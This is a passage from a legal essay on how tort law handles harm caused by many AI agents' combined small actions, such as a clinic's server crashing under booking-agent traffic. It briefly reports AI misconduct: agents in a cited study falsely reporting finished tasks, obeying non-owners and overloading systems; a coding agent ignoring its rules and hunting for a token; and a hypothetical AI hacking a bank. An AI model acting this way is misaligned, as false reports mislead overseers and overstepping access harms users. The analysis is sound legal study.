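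New Zealand's Court of Appeal had struck out the claim before trial. In its view, the old cases all involved a limited number of known polluters, all of them before the court. In February 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed, noting that many of the polluters in the river cases were never defendants. It held that an act doesn't have to be unlawful for some other reason to be a public nuisance, but it must substantially and unreasonably interfere with rights that people share as members of the public. The court also found it arguable that a defendant should answer for its own contribution, whatever others contribute.

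This decision only allowed a trial, so it settled less than its reputation suggests. The judges left for trial whether the companies' emissions were a substantial and unreasonable interference, and how the law should treat causation when millions of sources combine. According to Bar News' *The emergence of a climate change tort*, they also said that a court might take a different approach to causation when the claimant wants an injunction rather than damages. That reservation matters to the clinic, which wants damages. Smith's negligence claim also went forward, but according to Franks Ogilvie's *Smith v Fonterra Co-operative Group Ltd [2024] NZSC 5*, this was because it relied on much the same facts as the nuisance claim and would add little cost or delay. The decision is therefore weak support for extending the rule to negligence.

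The trial was due to start in April 2027 and now will not take place unless the law changes again. In August 2026 New Zealand's parliament voted by 67 to 53 to bar tort claims for harm that greenhouse gases cause through climate change. Bookman (2026), in *New Zealand’s Shameful Climate Tort Law*, describes the Act as the first national law to rule out such liability comprehensively. The New Zealand Government's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* named Smith's case and applied the bar to it. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change-related torts* reports that Smith has challenged the government's decision to introduce the legislation, and that Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori all promised to repeal it. Those parties won 58 of the 130 seats in the November election. The final count leaves the left with no way to form a government, according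 to MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*

The government justified the bar by arguing that lawsuits would create a "parallel and contradictory regime" beside the country's climate legislation. This objection is much weaker in the clinic's case, because Parliament sets New Zealand's emissions targets after weighing the effects on the whole economy, whereas a single clinic chose the limit of 60 requests a minute. The bar is also an exception for climate change only. The older rule about combined nuisances still applies to ordinary pollution, so neighbours can sue over ash or smells from a factory.

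In the German case, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer from Huaraz in Peru, sued the energy company RWE. He lives below a lake swollen by melting glaciers, and he wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his home from a flood. The part he claimed matched RWE's share of the world's industrial emissions, which was 0.38% by the end of the case. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that German property law could, in principle, make a large emitter pay towards such protection in proportion to its emissions, even though the emitter had permits and was thousands of miles away. But the court dismissed the claim because experts put the chance of floodwater reaching his house in the next thirty years at about 1%, and expected any such flood to do little damage.

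Lliuya could not appeal further. The judgment left open whether a claimant in more danger would win. Linklaters reports that Bavaria has since proposed barring private claims over the climate effects of emissions that the authorities had permitted. The proposal is still at an early stage in Germany's upper house. In the United States, a bill introduced in April 2026 would give energy companies similar protection.

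Both courts were willing to consider that a tiny, permitted contribution might be wrongful, but neither has made anybody pay for harm that had already happened. The clinic's case is easier because it can prove that its vaccines spoiled and doesn't need to predict a flood. But it is also harder because nobody published a running total of requests to the clinic, whereas RWE and the New Zealand companies had emitted for years while scientists publicly described total emissions.

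### What keeping to a limit proves

X's lawyers will probably argue first that X did exactly what the clinic asked, because each agent used half its published limit.

Permission from a public authority is usually weak protection against a neighbour's claim. In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), a dispute about noise from motor racing, the UK Supreme Court held that planning permission could not legalise a nuisance, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 12 Interactive key cases*. Lord Neuberger accepted that the details of a permission, such as a maximum noise level, could be a useful starting point for deciding what was reasonable. Similarly, in American negligence cases, a company can normally cite compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the circumstances called for more. Following the usual practice of an industry isn't conclusive either.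 In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about, and their owner was liable even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

The clinic's limit is better evidence for X than planning permission would be, because the injured party wrote it. The clinic also knew its server's capacity, which the visitors had no knowledge of. A visitor that relies on such a limit and sees no sign of trouble has usually taken reasonable care.

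But the limit applied to each agent, and X ran twenty-four. If they had all run at the limit, they would have sent 1,440 requests in a minute and crashed the server even without Y's and Z's agents. No sensible vendor would read the clinic's notice as permission to do that. The notice gave a safe rate for one agent under normal conditions. It didn't address how many agents one company could run at once, and only X knew it was running twenty-four.

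Contract terms raise a similar problem of interpretation. Suppose the clinic's terms of use also forbade visitors to "impair the service", as many websites' terms do. X would then have complied with the numerical limit but perhaps broken the broader term. If instead X had promised its own customers never to send more than ten requests a minute from one agent, breaking that promise would be useful but not conclusive evidence that X was careless towards the clinic, since X could hardly argue that a precaution it had advertised was unreasonable.

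X might also reply that the requests weren't its own, because the patients asked for the appointments and X only supplied the software. The fuel suppliers in *Smith* made the same argument, relying on foreign cases in which courts had refused to hold suppliers liable for a nuisance that their customers created, but the Supreme Court let the claims against them go to trial. This argument is weaker if X runs the agents on its own computers, because X then controls each request. A vendor that sells software for patients to run on their own phones is more like a fuel supplier.

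### A vendor that can see its own traffic

Suppose X has a dashboard that shows all its agents' traffic to each website. On the morning of the crash, it shows 720 requests to one small clinic in a minute. X can spread those requests over ten minutes, which none of its users could do. Its agents would then send 72 a minute, the total in the first minute would fall from 1,200 to 552, and the server would keep running, though some patients would wait a few minutes longer for an answer.

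Whether X was careless not to do this depends on the cost of the delay and the risk that it would remove. American judges often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose spreading out the requests costs X $1 a morning in slower service, and a careful vendor would expect an outage at a small clinic to cost about $5,000. If X has no reason to put the chance of an outage above 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 50 cents, and X can reasonably do nothing. If the dashboard shows that the same server slowed badly on several mornings that month, the chance of an outage from identical requests may be closer to 1 in 100. The expected loss is then $50, and leaving the requests bunched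 together to save $1 looks careless.

The calculation uses the loss X should have expected, not the $120,000 the clinic actually lost. If a court started from the fact that the vaccines spoiled, nearly every vendor would look careless in hindsight.

If seeing the traffic creates a duty, vendors may avoid monitoring it. Negligence law partly addresses this because courts consider what a reasonable company would have known as well as what the defendant knew. A vendor that could easily add up its own traffic would have trouble defending a decision not to. Expecting a vendor to measure other companies' traffic is much harder to justify, because it usually cannot see that traffic.

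The three vendors may be in different positions. X sent 720 requests and could have recognised a burst that size as a risk to a small server. Y sent 360, which is less clear. Z sent 120, and unless the server was already responding slowly or returning error messages, Z had no more reason to expect harm than the owner of the first wheelbarrow. That would change if Z's agent kept repeating its requests after the server signalled it to slow down, because Z would then have evidence of the combined load, even without knowing where it came from. A warning from the clinic would have a similar effect. Even a careless vendor can argue that its requests made no difference, which is a question of causation.

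### The type of harm and the exact way it happened

Courts do not normally require a defendant to foresee the details of an accident. This weakens X's further argument that nobody could have predicted this one, which involved a refrigerator and forty strangers during one busy minute.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked or dropped a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded, and he fell in and was badly burned. The House of Lords accepted that the explosion was unforeseeable but held the defendants liable because a child playing with a lamp might obviously get burned, and the boy suffered burns.

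A defendant is not liable if the whole type of harm was unforeseeable. Oxford University Press describes a tannery whose chemicals spilled on the floor, seeped into the ground and eventually contaminated a water company's supply. The tannery was not liable because nobody could have foreseen that type of damage at the time of the spills. A tannery that spilled the same chemicals after the danger became known could not use this defence.

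In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, lasting memory, a shared chat service and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, used resources without control and created denial-of-service conditions, in which a system becomes too overloaded or impaired to serve its users. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another, and agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

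The study is strong evidence against a vendor on remoteness. A company that released an agent after the study appeared would struggle to argue that an overloaded system was an unimaginable type of harm, or that nobody had thought of agents picking up bad habits from one another. The patient who had a stroke after the date change can use the finding about false reports of success, but only by analogy. Birch's agent accepted the new date and failed to pass it on, and a designer who knew that agents can falsely report success had good reason to build in a check.

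The study is weaker evidence that any particular vendor was careless. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and note that one example is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. They didn't try to measure how often each failure would occur in ordinary use, as P in Hand's formula requires. The agents could change their own instructions and use tools without restriction, so a vendor with tighter controls could fairly say that its product was different. Humans started most of the agents' actions. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to help with email spoofing, and in another test agents coordinated with each other about a suspicious request.

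The clinic's accident also differs from anything a study of six agents on two chat servers could show. The clinic's forty visitors did not talk to one another, nobody attacked them, and they made no mistakes. X should have foreseen an overload mainly because servers have always had limits and X knew how many agents it ran. The study is more relevant to chains, where one company's agent relies on reports from another company's agent.

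The answer will often depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. *Hughes* supports a broad description, such as property damage rather than spoiled medicine, but judges have never agreed on a formula for choosing the description.

### Losses that are only financial

The clinic has a stronger legal position because the crash spoiled its vaccines. If the crash had only closed its booking system for a day, the clinic might have had no negligence claim, even against a plainly careless vendor.

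Under the economic loss rule, courts in England and most American states generally refuse to award compensation when careless conduct costs a stranger money without injuring that person or damaging their property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly damaged an electricity cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the metal in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit on four more batches it could have melted while the power was off, although all three losses were foreseeable results of the same mistake.

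| Loss | Likely result in negligence under the English approach |
|---|---|
| The clinic's spoiled vaccines | Recoverable, as damage to property |
| Profit the clinic would have made on those vaccines | Recoverable, because it follows from the damage |
| Fees lost because patients couldn't book | Probably not recoverable |
| Rental firms' lost business after the PocketOS deletion | Probably not recoverable from companies with which they had no dealings |
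| PocketOS's own deleted records | Uncertain, because it is disputed whether data counts as property for this purpose |

The rule produces an odd result for the clinic. If it had been more careful and put its refrigerator on a separate system, it would have lost only fees in the same crash, and it probably could not have recovered them.

Judges mainly fear that liability would have no limit. If an overloaded payment server stops 10,000 shops from taking cards, their suppliers, landlords and staff may also lose money, and the vendor that caused the overload could owe sums far out of proportion to its fault. Requiring property damage sets a crude limit. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court used this reasoning to reject claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. California's broad duty of ordinary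 care would therefore help the clinic much less with its claim for lost fees than with its claim for the vaccines.

The objection that the line between physical damage and purely financial loss is arbitrary is a good one, because lost income can harm a small business more than a damaged wall can. The rule is particularly awkward when applied to agents, which mostly act on bookings, accounts and records, where a mistake may cause no physical damage. It could defeat many claims before a judge considered whether combined steps can be wrongful.

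A court may still recognise a duty if the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, as an adviser does, or had another special relationship with the claimant. PocketOS's customers could try to show that Railway knew they depended on its storage, but merely knowing that customers have customers is rarely enough. Contract claims are unaffected, so the rental firms could still bring them against PocketOS. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for financial harm would not help the clinic, because its visitors behaved well.

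Singapore's courts are more open to these claims. Since *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), they have applied the same test of foreseeability, proximity and policy to financial loss as to physical damage. The clinic could at least argue there that it established a relationship with the vendors that sent agents by publishing a limit for those agents. A vendor would answer that a notice addressed to all agents creates no relationship with any particular vendor.

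A claimant could also sue in public nuisance, and English courts have sometimes allowed businesses to recover financial losses this way. But the harm must affect a section of the public, and the claimant must usually show special damage beyond what everybody else suffered. A crash that closed one clinic's booking page would probably not qualify. A business with unusual losses would have a better argument if agents overloaded an entire city's emergency line. The New Zealand Supreme Court has suggested that the special damage requirement needs reconsidering.

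## Whether each small step counts as a cause

Suppose the clinic convinces a court that all three vendors were careless. Z can still reply that its carelessness made no difference, because X's and Y's agents would have crashed the server anyway. This is true, and under the ordinary test of causation it is usually a complete defence. But each of the forty patients could truthfully say the same about their own agent. If the court accepted this defence from everyone, it would have to find that no agent caused the crash, even though the forty agents together crashed the server.

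### Removing an agent or a vendor

For the clinic, the result of the but-for test depends on how much conduct the court takes out of the story at once.

| What the court removes | Requests left | Does the server fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 1,170 | Yes |
| Z's 4 agents | 1,080 | Yes |
| Y's 12 agents | 840 | No |
| X's 24 agents | 480 | No |

Under this test, no single agent is a cause. X and Y count as causes, but Z doesn't. Z's agents behaved exactly like X's, and the only reason Z doesn't count as a cause is that it had fewer of them.

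In negligence cases, the court normally compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken care. A careful X would still have sent some requests. If it would have spread them over ten minutes, the server would have survived, so X's carelessness caused the crash. But if it would only have trimmed its burst from 720 requests to 600, the total would have been 1,080 and the server would still have failed. X could then admit that it was careless but deny that this caused the crash. The outcome changes at a burst of 520 requests, so the clinic has a reason to argue that due care required a demanding precaution, and X that a modest one was enough.

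### Sets that were only just large enough

The sufficient-set test, which lawyers usually call the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), avoids the conclusion that nobody crashed the server. It asks whether the agent belonged to some group of actual visitors that was large enough to crash the server with it and too small without it. If L(S) is the number of requests from a group S of the other agents, an agent that sent 30 requests is a cause if at least one group satisfies

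L(S) ≤ 1,000 < L(S) + 30

Any 33 of the agents together sent 990 requests, and adding a 34th brings the total to 1,020. Each of the forty can be counted as the 34th, regardless of whose requests arrived last, so all forty are causes, including Z's four.

The same test gives a different answer if the court treats each vendor's requests as a block. X and Y together sent 1,080 requests, which was enough. X and Z together sent 840, and Y and Z sent 480, neither of which was enough. Every combination that was enough would still have been enough without Z, so Z isn't a cause.

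Richard Wright, the American legal scholar who developed the test, would break up the blocks. X's 24 agents, six of Y's and Z's four make a group of 34, all of which visited the clinic and all of which the group needed. This restores the clinic's argument against Z, but once a court starts breaking up blocks, it is hard to know where to stop. Any 1,001 requests were enough, and no fewer would do, so a stranger who loaded the clinic's home page once during that minute would also be a cause of the spoiled vaccines.

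### What could justify grouping by vendor

The best reason to count X's 24 agents together is that X made one decision about all of them when it released software that didn't stagger their requests. Tort law applies to the conduct of a person or company, and the agents are neither. If the court asks what would have happened without X's careless decision, all 720 requests change at once.

Common ownership is a much weaker reason. Suppose X had run its agents through six subsidiaries with four agents each. Removing any one subsidiary would leave 1,080 requests, so none of the six would be a but-for cause, and X could have escaped the test just by registering subsidiaries. Or suppose Y had bought Z the day before the crash. Together they sent 480 requests, and the server would have survived without them. Z's agents would have become part of a but-for cause even though their requests had not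 changed.

If the court groups the requests by decision, it has to find out who made the decision that mattered, and that may not have been a vendor. If all three vendors rented a model that looked for appointments on the hour by default, the model's developer brought all 1,200 requests into the same minute. If each patient chose the time, there may be no shared decision by which to group the requests. X, Y and Z had no common plan, so a court would also have no good reason to treat them as one actor.

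Grouping by decision suits a negligence claim because the clinic must identify a careless decision anyway. Z still does not meet the but-for test, since Z's only decision affected 120 requests. To hold Z liable, the clinic needs a court willing to depart from that test.

### The American rules and trivial contributions

The American Law Institute's most recent general summary of tort law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, adopts the but-for test in section 26. Section 27 makes an exception for harm with more than one sufficient cause. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, each fire counts as a cause, even if one started innocently.

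None of the vendors could have crashed the server alone, so the main text of section 27 doesn't cover them. The official commentary goes further, with an example in which three people independently lean on a parked car and send it over a mountainside, when any two of them would have been enough. All three count as causes. The clinic would rely on this example against Z, and would use Wright's answer if Z insisted on being treated as a block.

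Under Section 36, someone who made only a trivial contribution to a harm isn't liable for it if the causes were more than enough to produce it. The section doesn't set a percentage below which a contribution is trivial. The stranger who loaded one page would surely qualify, but Z would have trouble describing a tenth of the traffic as trivial. A single patient's agent sent 2.5% of the traffic, which might or might not count as trivial, though the patient probably wasn't careless anyway.

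The protection applies only when the harm would have happened anyway. If other visitors had sent exactly 1,000 requests, one more would have been a but-for cause, and section 36 would not excuse its sender, however small the contribution. The sender would have to rely on having taken reasonable care.

A court also shouldn't assume that a small contribution is trivial. If 1,200 vendors had each carelessly sent one request, every contribution would be less than a tenth of 1%, and excusing them all would again mean that nobody crashed the server. It makes more sense to compare each contribution with the others. One request is trivial compared with X's 720, but not when each of the other 1,199 vendors also sent only one.

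The Restatement doesn't bind judges, and many American courts still ask juries whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A jury applying that test might easily find that X was a substantial factor and Z wasn't, without working through the sets.

### Material contribution in England

English law has a more limited exception. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources. His employer was at fault for the dust from only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had materially contributed to the disease, meaning its contribution was more than negligible.

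The final version of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, adds a discussion of this principle. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed the principle more generally and that the taskforce sees no reason why it couldn't apply to AI. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the principle requires several wrongdoers and damage that would not have happened without their combined wrongs.

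The vendors could meet those conditions. Suppose that X would have sent 600 requests and Y would have sent 250 if they had been careful, and that Z did nothing careless.

| Who takes care | X | Y | Z | Total | Does the server fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither X nor Y | 720 | 360 | 120 | 1,200 | Yes |
| X only | 600 | 360 | 120 | 1,080 | Yes |
| Y only | 720 | 250 | 120 | 1,090 | Yes |
| Both | 600 | 250 | 120 | 970 | No |

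X and Y can each say that its own care alone would not have saved the server. But the server would have survived if both had been careful, so both would be liable under the principle as Mandagere describes it.

Suppose that Y's 360 requests were reasonable, so X is the only wrongdoer. X's extra 120 requests still made no difference by themselves, and the principle no longer applies because there is no second wrong to combine with them, so X would escape liability. The American commentary supports the opposite result, since under section 27 a competing cause can be innocent. The same facts could therefore make X liable in an American state but not in England.

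The taskforce's example doesn't show the gap very clearly. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. If the threshold is 100 units and each plant discharges 60, removing either plant keeps pollution below the threshold. Each is an ordinary but-for cause, and the claimant needs no special principle. The principle matters if a third careless plant also discharges 60 units. The river then holds 180, and removing any one plant still leaves 120, so none is a but-for cause.

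### Covid-19 and the twenty people pushing a bus

The fullest modern discussion in English law of causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient comes from an insurance dispute. In March 2020 the government restricted businesses across the country because of Covid-19. Many firms had policies covering losses that followed a case of a notifiable disease within a set distance, such as 25 miles. Their insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions even if a particular firm's area had had no cases. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt (2021) accepted that this was probably true but decided that the policies still covered the losses. They treated each case of the disease as a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions.

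They discussed a hypothetical in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's push destroyed the bus. They took the same view of several polluters who discharge hazardous waste into one river. The clinic's forty agents fit this description, except that the people pushing the bus knew what they were doing together.

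One insurer's lawyer proposed a more moderate test, in which the court would ask whether all the cases inside the 25-mile circle, taken together, had a similar effect to all those outside it. The judges rejected this as unworkable. Nobody could say whether the local cases would have to make up half the total, or 40%, or 30%, and a firm's cover would depend on how many people had fallen ill elsewhere. Grouping by vendor has a similar weakness, because whether Z counts as a cause depends on how many agents X and Y run.

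But the clinic can't apply the whole decision to tort. The insurers had agreed to pay for certain events, so the judges only had to work out what the policies covered, and fault was irrelevant. Some of the policies also had low limits, such as £100,000 for any one loss. Z made no such agreement and has no such limit. The judges also accepted that, in the vast majority of cases in any field, an event does not cause something that would have happened without it.

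Some scholars deny that a teaspoon of water added to a flood is a cause of the damage. Wright disagrees. He argues that if a million people each added a teaspoonful and none of them contributed to the flood, the flood would be a miracle. He would excuse someone who adds a trivial amount to a much larger flood because holding them responsible would be unfair, but he would still count their teaspoonful as a cause. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt thought that whether something counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. A claim for damages is a different reason for asking than a claim on an insurance policy, so the bus example supports the clinic's reasoning but doesn't guarantee the result.

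### Thousands of offenders and one victim

The US Supreme Court faced the problem on a far larger scale in a criminal case. A woman known in court as Amy had been sexually abused as a child, and thousands of people later obtained images of the abuse. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing child sexual abuse images, two of which showed her. Amy sought close to $3.4 million from him for lost income and treatment costs, under a statute that requires offenders to compensate their victims.

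The trial court awarded Amy nothing because the government couldn't prove which losses she would have avoided if Paroline had not had the images. An appeals court held instead that each possessor was liable for her entire loss. Kennedy (2014), writing for the majority in *Paroline v. United States*, agreed that nobody could show but-for causation. Thousands of others would have seen the images without Paroline, and Amy didn't know who he was. The US Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* records that the government and Amy both argued that he was a cause if the court considered all the offenders together.

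The court ruled, by five votes to four, that Paroline had to pay for part of Amy's loss but not all of it. Offenders could not avoid liability by pointing to one another. SCOTUSblog's *Paroline v. United States* summarises the holding as making defendants liable only for "the consequences and gravity of their own conduct". Judges would have to set an amount that reflected Paroline's relative role and was more than a token sum. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the statute gave no way to calculate such an amount and so allowed no award. Justice Sotomayor would have let Amy recover the whole loss from Paroline. In 2018 Congress kept the relative-role approach but set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant in such cases.

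The decision shows that an American court can treat a tiny contribution as a cause without making the contributor liable for the entire harm. But it fits the clinic's case poorly, because the court was interpreting a criminal statute and every contributor had knowingly committed a serious crime. Z may have done no more than send 120 requests.

The two kinds of harm also grow differently. Kennedy thought Amy's trauma would probably have been less if ten people rather than thousands had seen the images. Each offender may therefore have added to it, even if nobody could measure how much. The government suggested in a further brief that a court might use an incremental but-for test, which would look for the extra harm caused by one more offender. That test wouldn't help the clinic, because the first 1,000 requests did no damage, the next one crashed the server, and the remaining 199 added nothing.

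### When nobody can tell whose act did it

In the cases so far, everyone knows that each contribution reached the victim. A different problem arises when only one of several acts did the harm and nobody can say which. Suppose one agent from each vendor works in the clinic's booking system overnight, and by morning one of the three has deleted the appointment list. The other two did no damage, so the sufficient-set test does not help.

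Courts have developed several exceptions for this kind of uncertainty, each with its own conditions.

| Case | What the claimant couldn't prove | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948) | Which of two hunters had shot him in the eye | Both had fired carelessly towards him, and he sued both | Each hunter was liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his |
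| *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (California, 1980) | Which company had made the drug that her mother took in pregnancy | The companies' products were interchangeable, she wasn't to blame for the gap in her evidence, and she sued makers of a substantial share of the market | Each maker owed a part matching its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made that drug |
| *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (England, 2002) | Which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer | Each employer had wrongly exposed the worker, and science could not identify the source | It was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk |

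*Summers* would help the clinic if all three vendors had been careless and all three were defendants. If Z had been careful, the clinic couldn't make Z prove that its agent didn't delete the list, even though Z's agent might have done so. A clinic that can't identify every agent that visited that night has a further problem, because an unidentified agent may have deleted the list.

Dividing liability by market share suits a drug that many companies made to the same formula. Agents vary much more, since each vendor chooses its own tools, instructions and permissions. The cases would be more alike if all three vendors had built in the same faulty component. Even then, a vendor's share of the agents in the clinic's system that night would be a better guide than its share of national sales.

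*Fairchild* differs from material contribution because it allows a court to hold an employer liable even though its asbestos might have played no part in the worker's disease. In *Bonnington*, the dust for which the employer was at fault had certainly reached the worker's lungs and contributed to his disease. The taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to take an approach similar to *Fairchild*. However, A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that courts have not applied the rule outside personal injury, which does not include harm to an appointment list.

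A court would also want to know whether the cause really cannot be discovered. Scientists could not trace a tumour to one employer's asbestos fibres, but an expert can often run the same AI model again with different inputs or safeguards. The taskforce expects such experiments to fill some of the gaps. If the cause is unknown only because a vendor kept no log, the problem is missing evidence rather than a limit of science.

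Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that lawyers should try the existing rules on multiple and uncertain causes before they invent new ones for AI. Some of these rules depend on probability. Suppose the evidence makes it 45% likely that X's agent deleted the list, 35% likely that Y's did and 20% likely that Z's did. If the clinic must show that a particular defendant was more likely than not responsible, it loses against all three, although one of them certainly did it. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules by legal scholars, would instead treat each as a cause to the extent of its likelihood. X would then be liable for 45% of a loss that it probably didn't cause. Over hundreds of similar accidents, each vendor's payments would come close to the losses it had caused, but this averaging doesn't help a vendor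 that faces only one accident.

### When a later act breaks the chain

An early step can be a but-for cause of harm and still not lead to liability, because someone else's later act replaces it as the legal cause. In the stroke case, Birch's agent failed to pass on the new surgery date, and Cedar's agent then sent the reminder that led the patient to stop her medicine too early. Birch might argue that Cedar's reminder broke the chain of causation.

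The argument should fail. Courts generally ask whether the later act was part of the danger that made the earlier conduct careless. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders slipped away from their supervisors and damaged a yacht while trying to leave an island. Their act was deliberate, but it was what the officers should have guarded against, so it did not protect the Home Office. Similarly, the point of passing on a new date is to stop others from acting on the old one.

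According to Mandagere, the taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child. A child's act, even a deliberate one, usually doesn't break the chain of causation, because children have only limited autonomy. The comparison works quite well between a vendor and its own agent. It is less useful when the later agent belongs to another company, because that company also made choices about testing and permissions, and a court would then look at its conduct. Ordinary carelessness by a later party is usually foreseeable and rarely excuses the earlier party, though something extraordinary might.

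A malicious human is more likely than an autonomous AI to break the chain of causation. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. When an AI acts autonomously, the starting point is that the company could be liable unless the harm was unforeseeable. X would have a good defence if a hacker had taken over its 24 agents despite reasonable security and used them to flood the clinic, but not if the agents had flooded the clinic while trying to find appointments.

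PocketOS falls somewhere between these examples. Railway could argue that the coding agent's decision to search for a token was an independent act. But an overly powerful token is dangerous because a person or program may misuse it. A person who approves a step may also break the chain of causation, depending on what they knew. A tired employee who clicks "approve" on the fortieth request of the day is a foreseeable weakness in the system, but an engineer who reads and understands a warning that the live database will be deleted, and goes ahead, has made a new decision.

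The effect of greater autonomy on liability is disputed. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes the taskforce to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable without developing the law. Both can be true if autonomy strengthens the moral case against the developer but makes the particular harm harder to foresee.

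Kim would reject the idea that an agent can be an intervening cause. On this view, AI only passes on the effects of many people's decisions, and the hard part is finding which decisions mattered. Kim also wrote that a machine-learning system can't violate its instructions. That is true of the mathematical rules it was trained with, but PocketOS's agent did ignore its written rules. Kim's legal conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about instructions, and California has reached a conclusion close to Kim's by statute. AB 316 forbids a company from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so the company can't argue that its own agent broke the causal chain. A company that blames somebody else's agent may have more room to argue.

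### How people choose between a human and an AI

American juries often decide whether something was a cause, and they may not reason as the legal tests require. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. Each participant read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. Participants also gave separate ratings for blame, foreseeability and how likely the losses would have been without that party.

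In the first experiment, a user named Henry Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank. On average, the fifty participants rated the AI 80 for causality and Brown 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions.

| Who chose what | Causality of the AI | Causality of the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 |
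| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the other party. On a pure but-for test, the two should have received about the same causality score, but the user scored 20 points higher. Participants seem to have included control and intention in their idea of a cause.

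The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the bank and the human did it, participants rated the human about 83 and the AI about 57. Humans were thus rated higher than the AI whether they gave the order or carried it out. When the AI told the human only to make money and the human thought of hacking, the human scored over 90 and the AI under 30.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had either skipped its security tests or ignored what they showed. Participants saw this developer as a major cause, even though it was furthest from the theft. When the AI had chosen to hack, they rated the developer about as highly as the AI, and the user's rating fell significantly. In the last experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the tool scored 78, the model 69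 and the user 25, about half the user's score for the same request in the second experiment.

A defendant in a chain of agents could use this result. If the user's lawyer can halve the user's apparent role by describing the software in two parts, describing six companies' agents may reduce it further. Participants didn't have to divide a fixed total, so adding a party didn't automatically lower the user's rating. Carro and Lagnado connect the result to earlier research in which people held each contributor less responsible when several had done more than enough to cause an outcome. If jurors do the same, they will be inclined to be lenient toward all three of the clinic's vendors, which is the mistake the sufficient-set test was meant to prevent.

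The experiments are weaker evidence about verdicts. Participants read a short story with the facts already settled, without a judge's instructions, arguments from opposing lawyers or discussion with fellow jurors. They rated the AI itself, which no court can hold liable, and every version of the story involved an obvious crime rather than forty harmless requests. The findings are also less relevant in England, where a judge sitting alone decides nearly all negligence claims and must give reasons that an appeal court can check.

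## Whether the loss can be divided, and how shares are set

If a court counts X, Y and Z all as causes of the crash, it still has to decide how much of the $120,000 each should bear. Lawyers use "apportionment" for two different ways of doing this. A court can divide a loss by cause, finding the part that each party's conduct produced. Or it can share a loss by fault, accepting that the parties produced it together and asking how much each was to blame. The court divides by cause first, because that determines what is left to share by fault.

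In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), the English Court of Appeal divided the loss between two injuries, then set shares for the injury that had two causes. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Hospital doctors then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore all of the loss from the fall, because the hospital trust had nothing to do with it. The court held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%, since Mrs Webb would never have met the doctors without the fall. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

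*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) explains that the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment recommends two steps. The jury first divides the damages into parts that can't be divided further, and then sets percentages of responsibility for each part.

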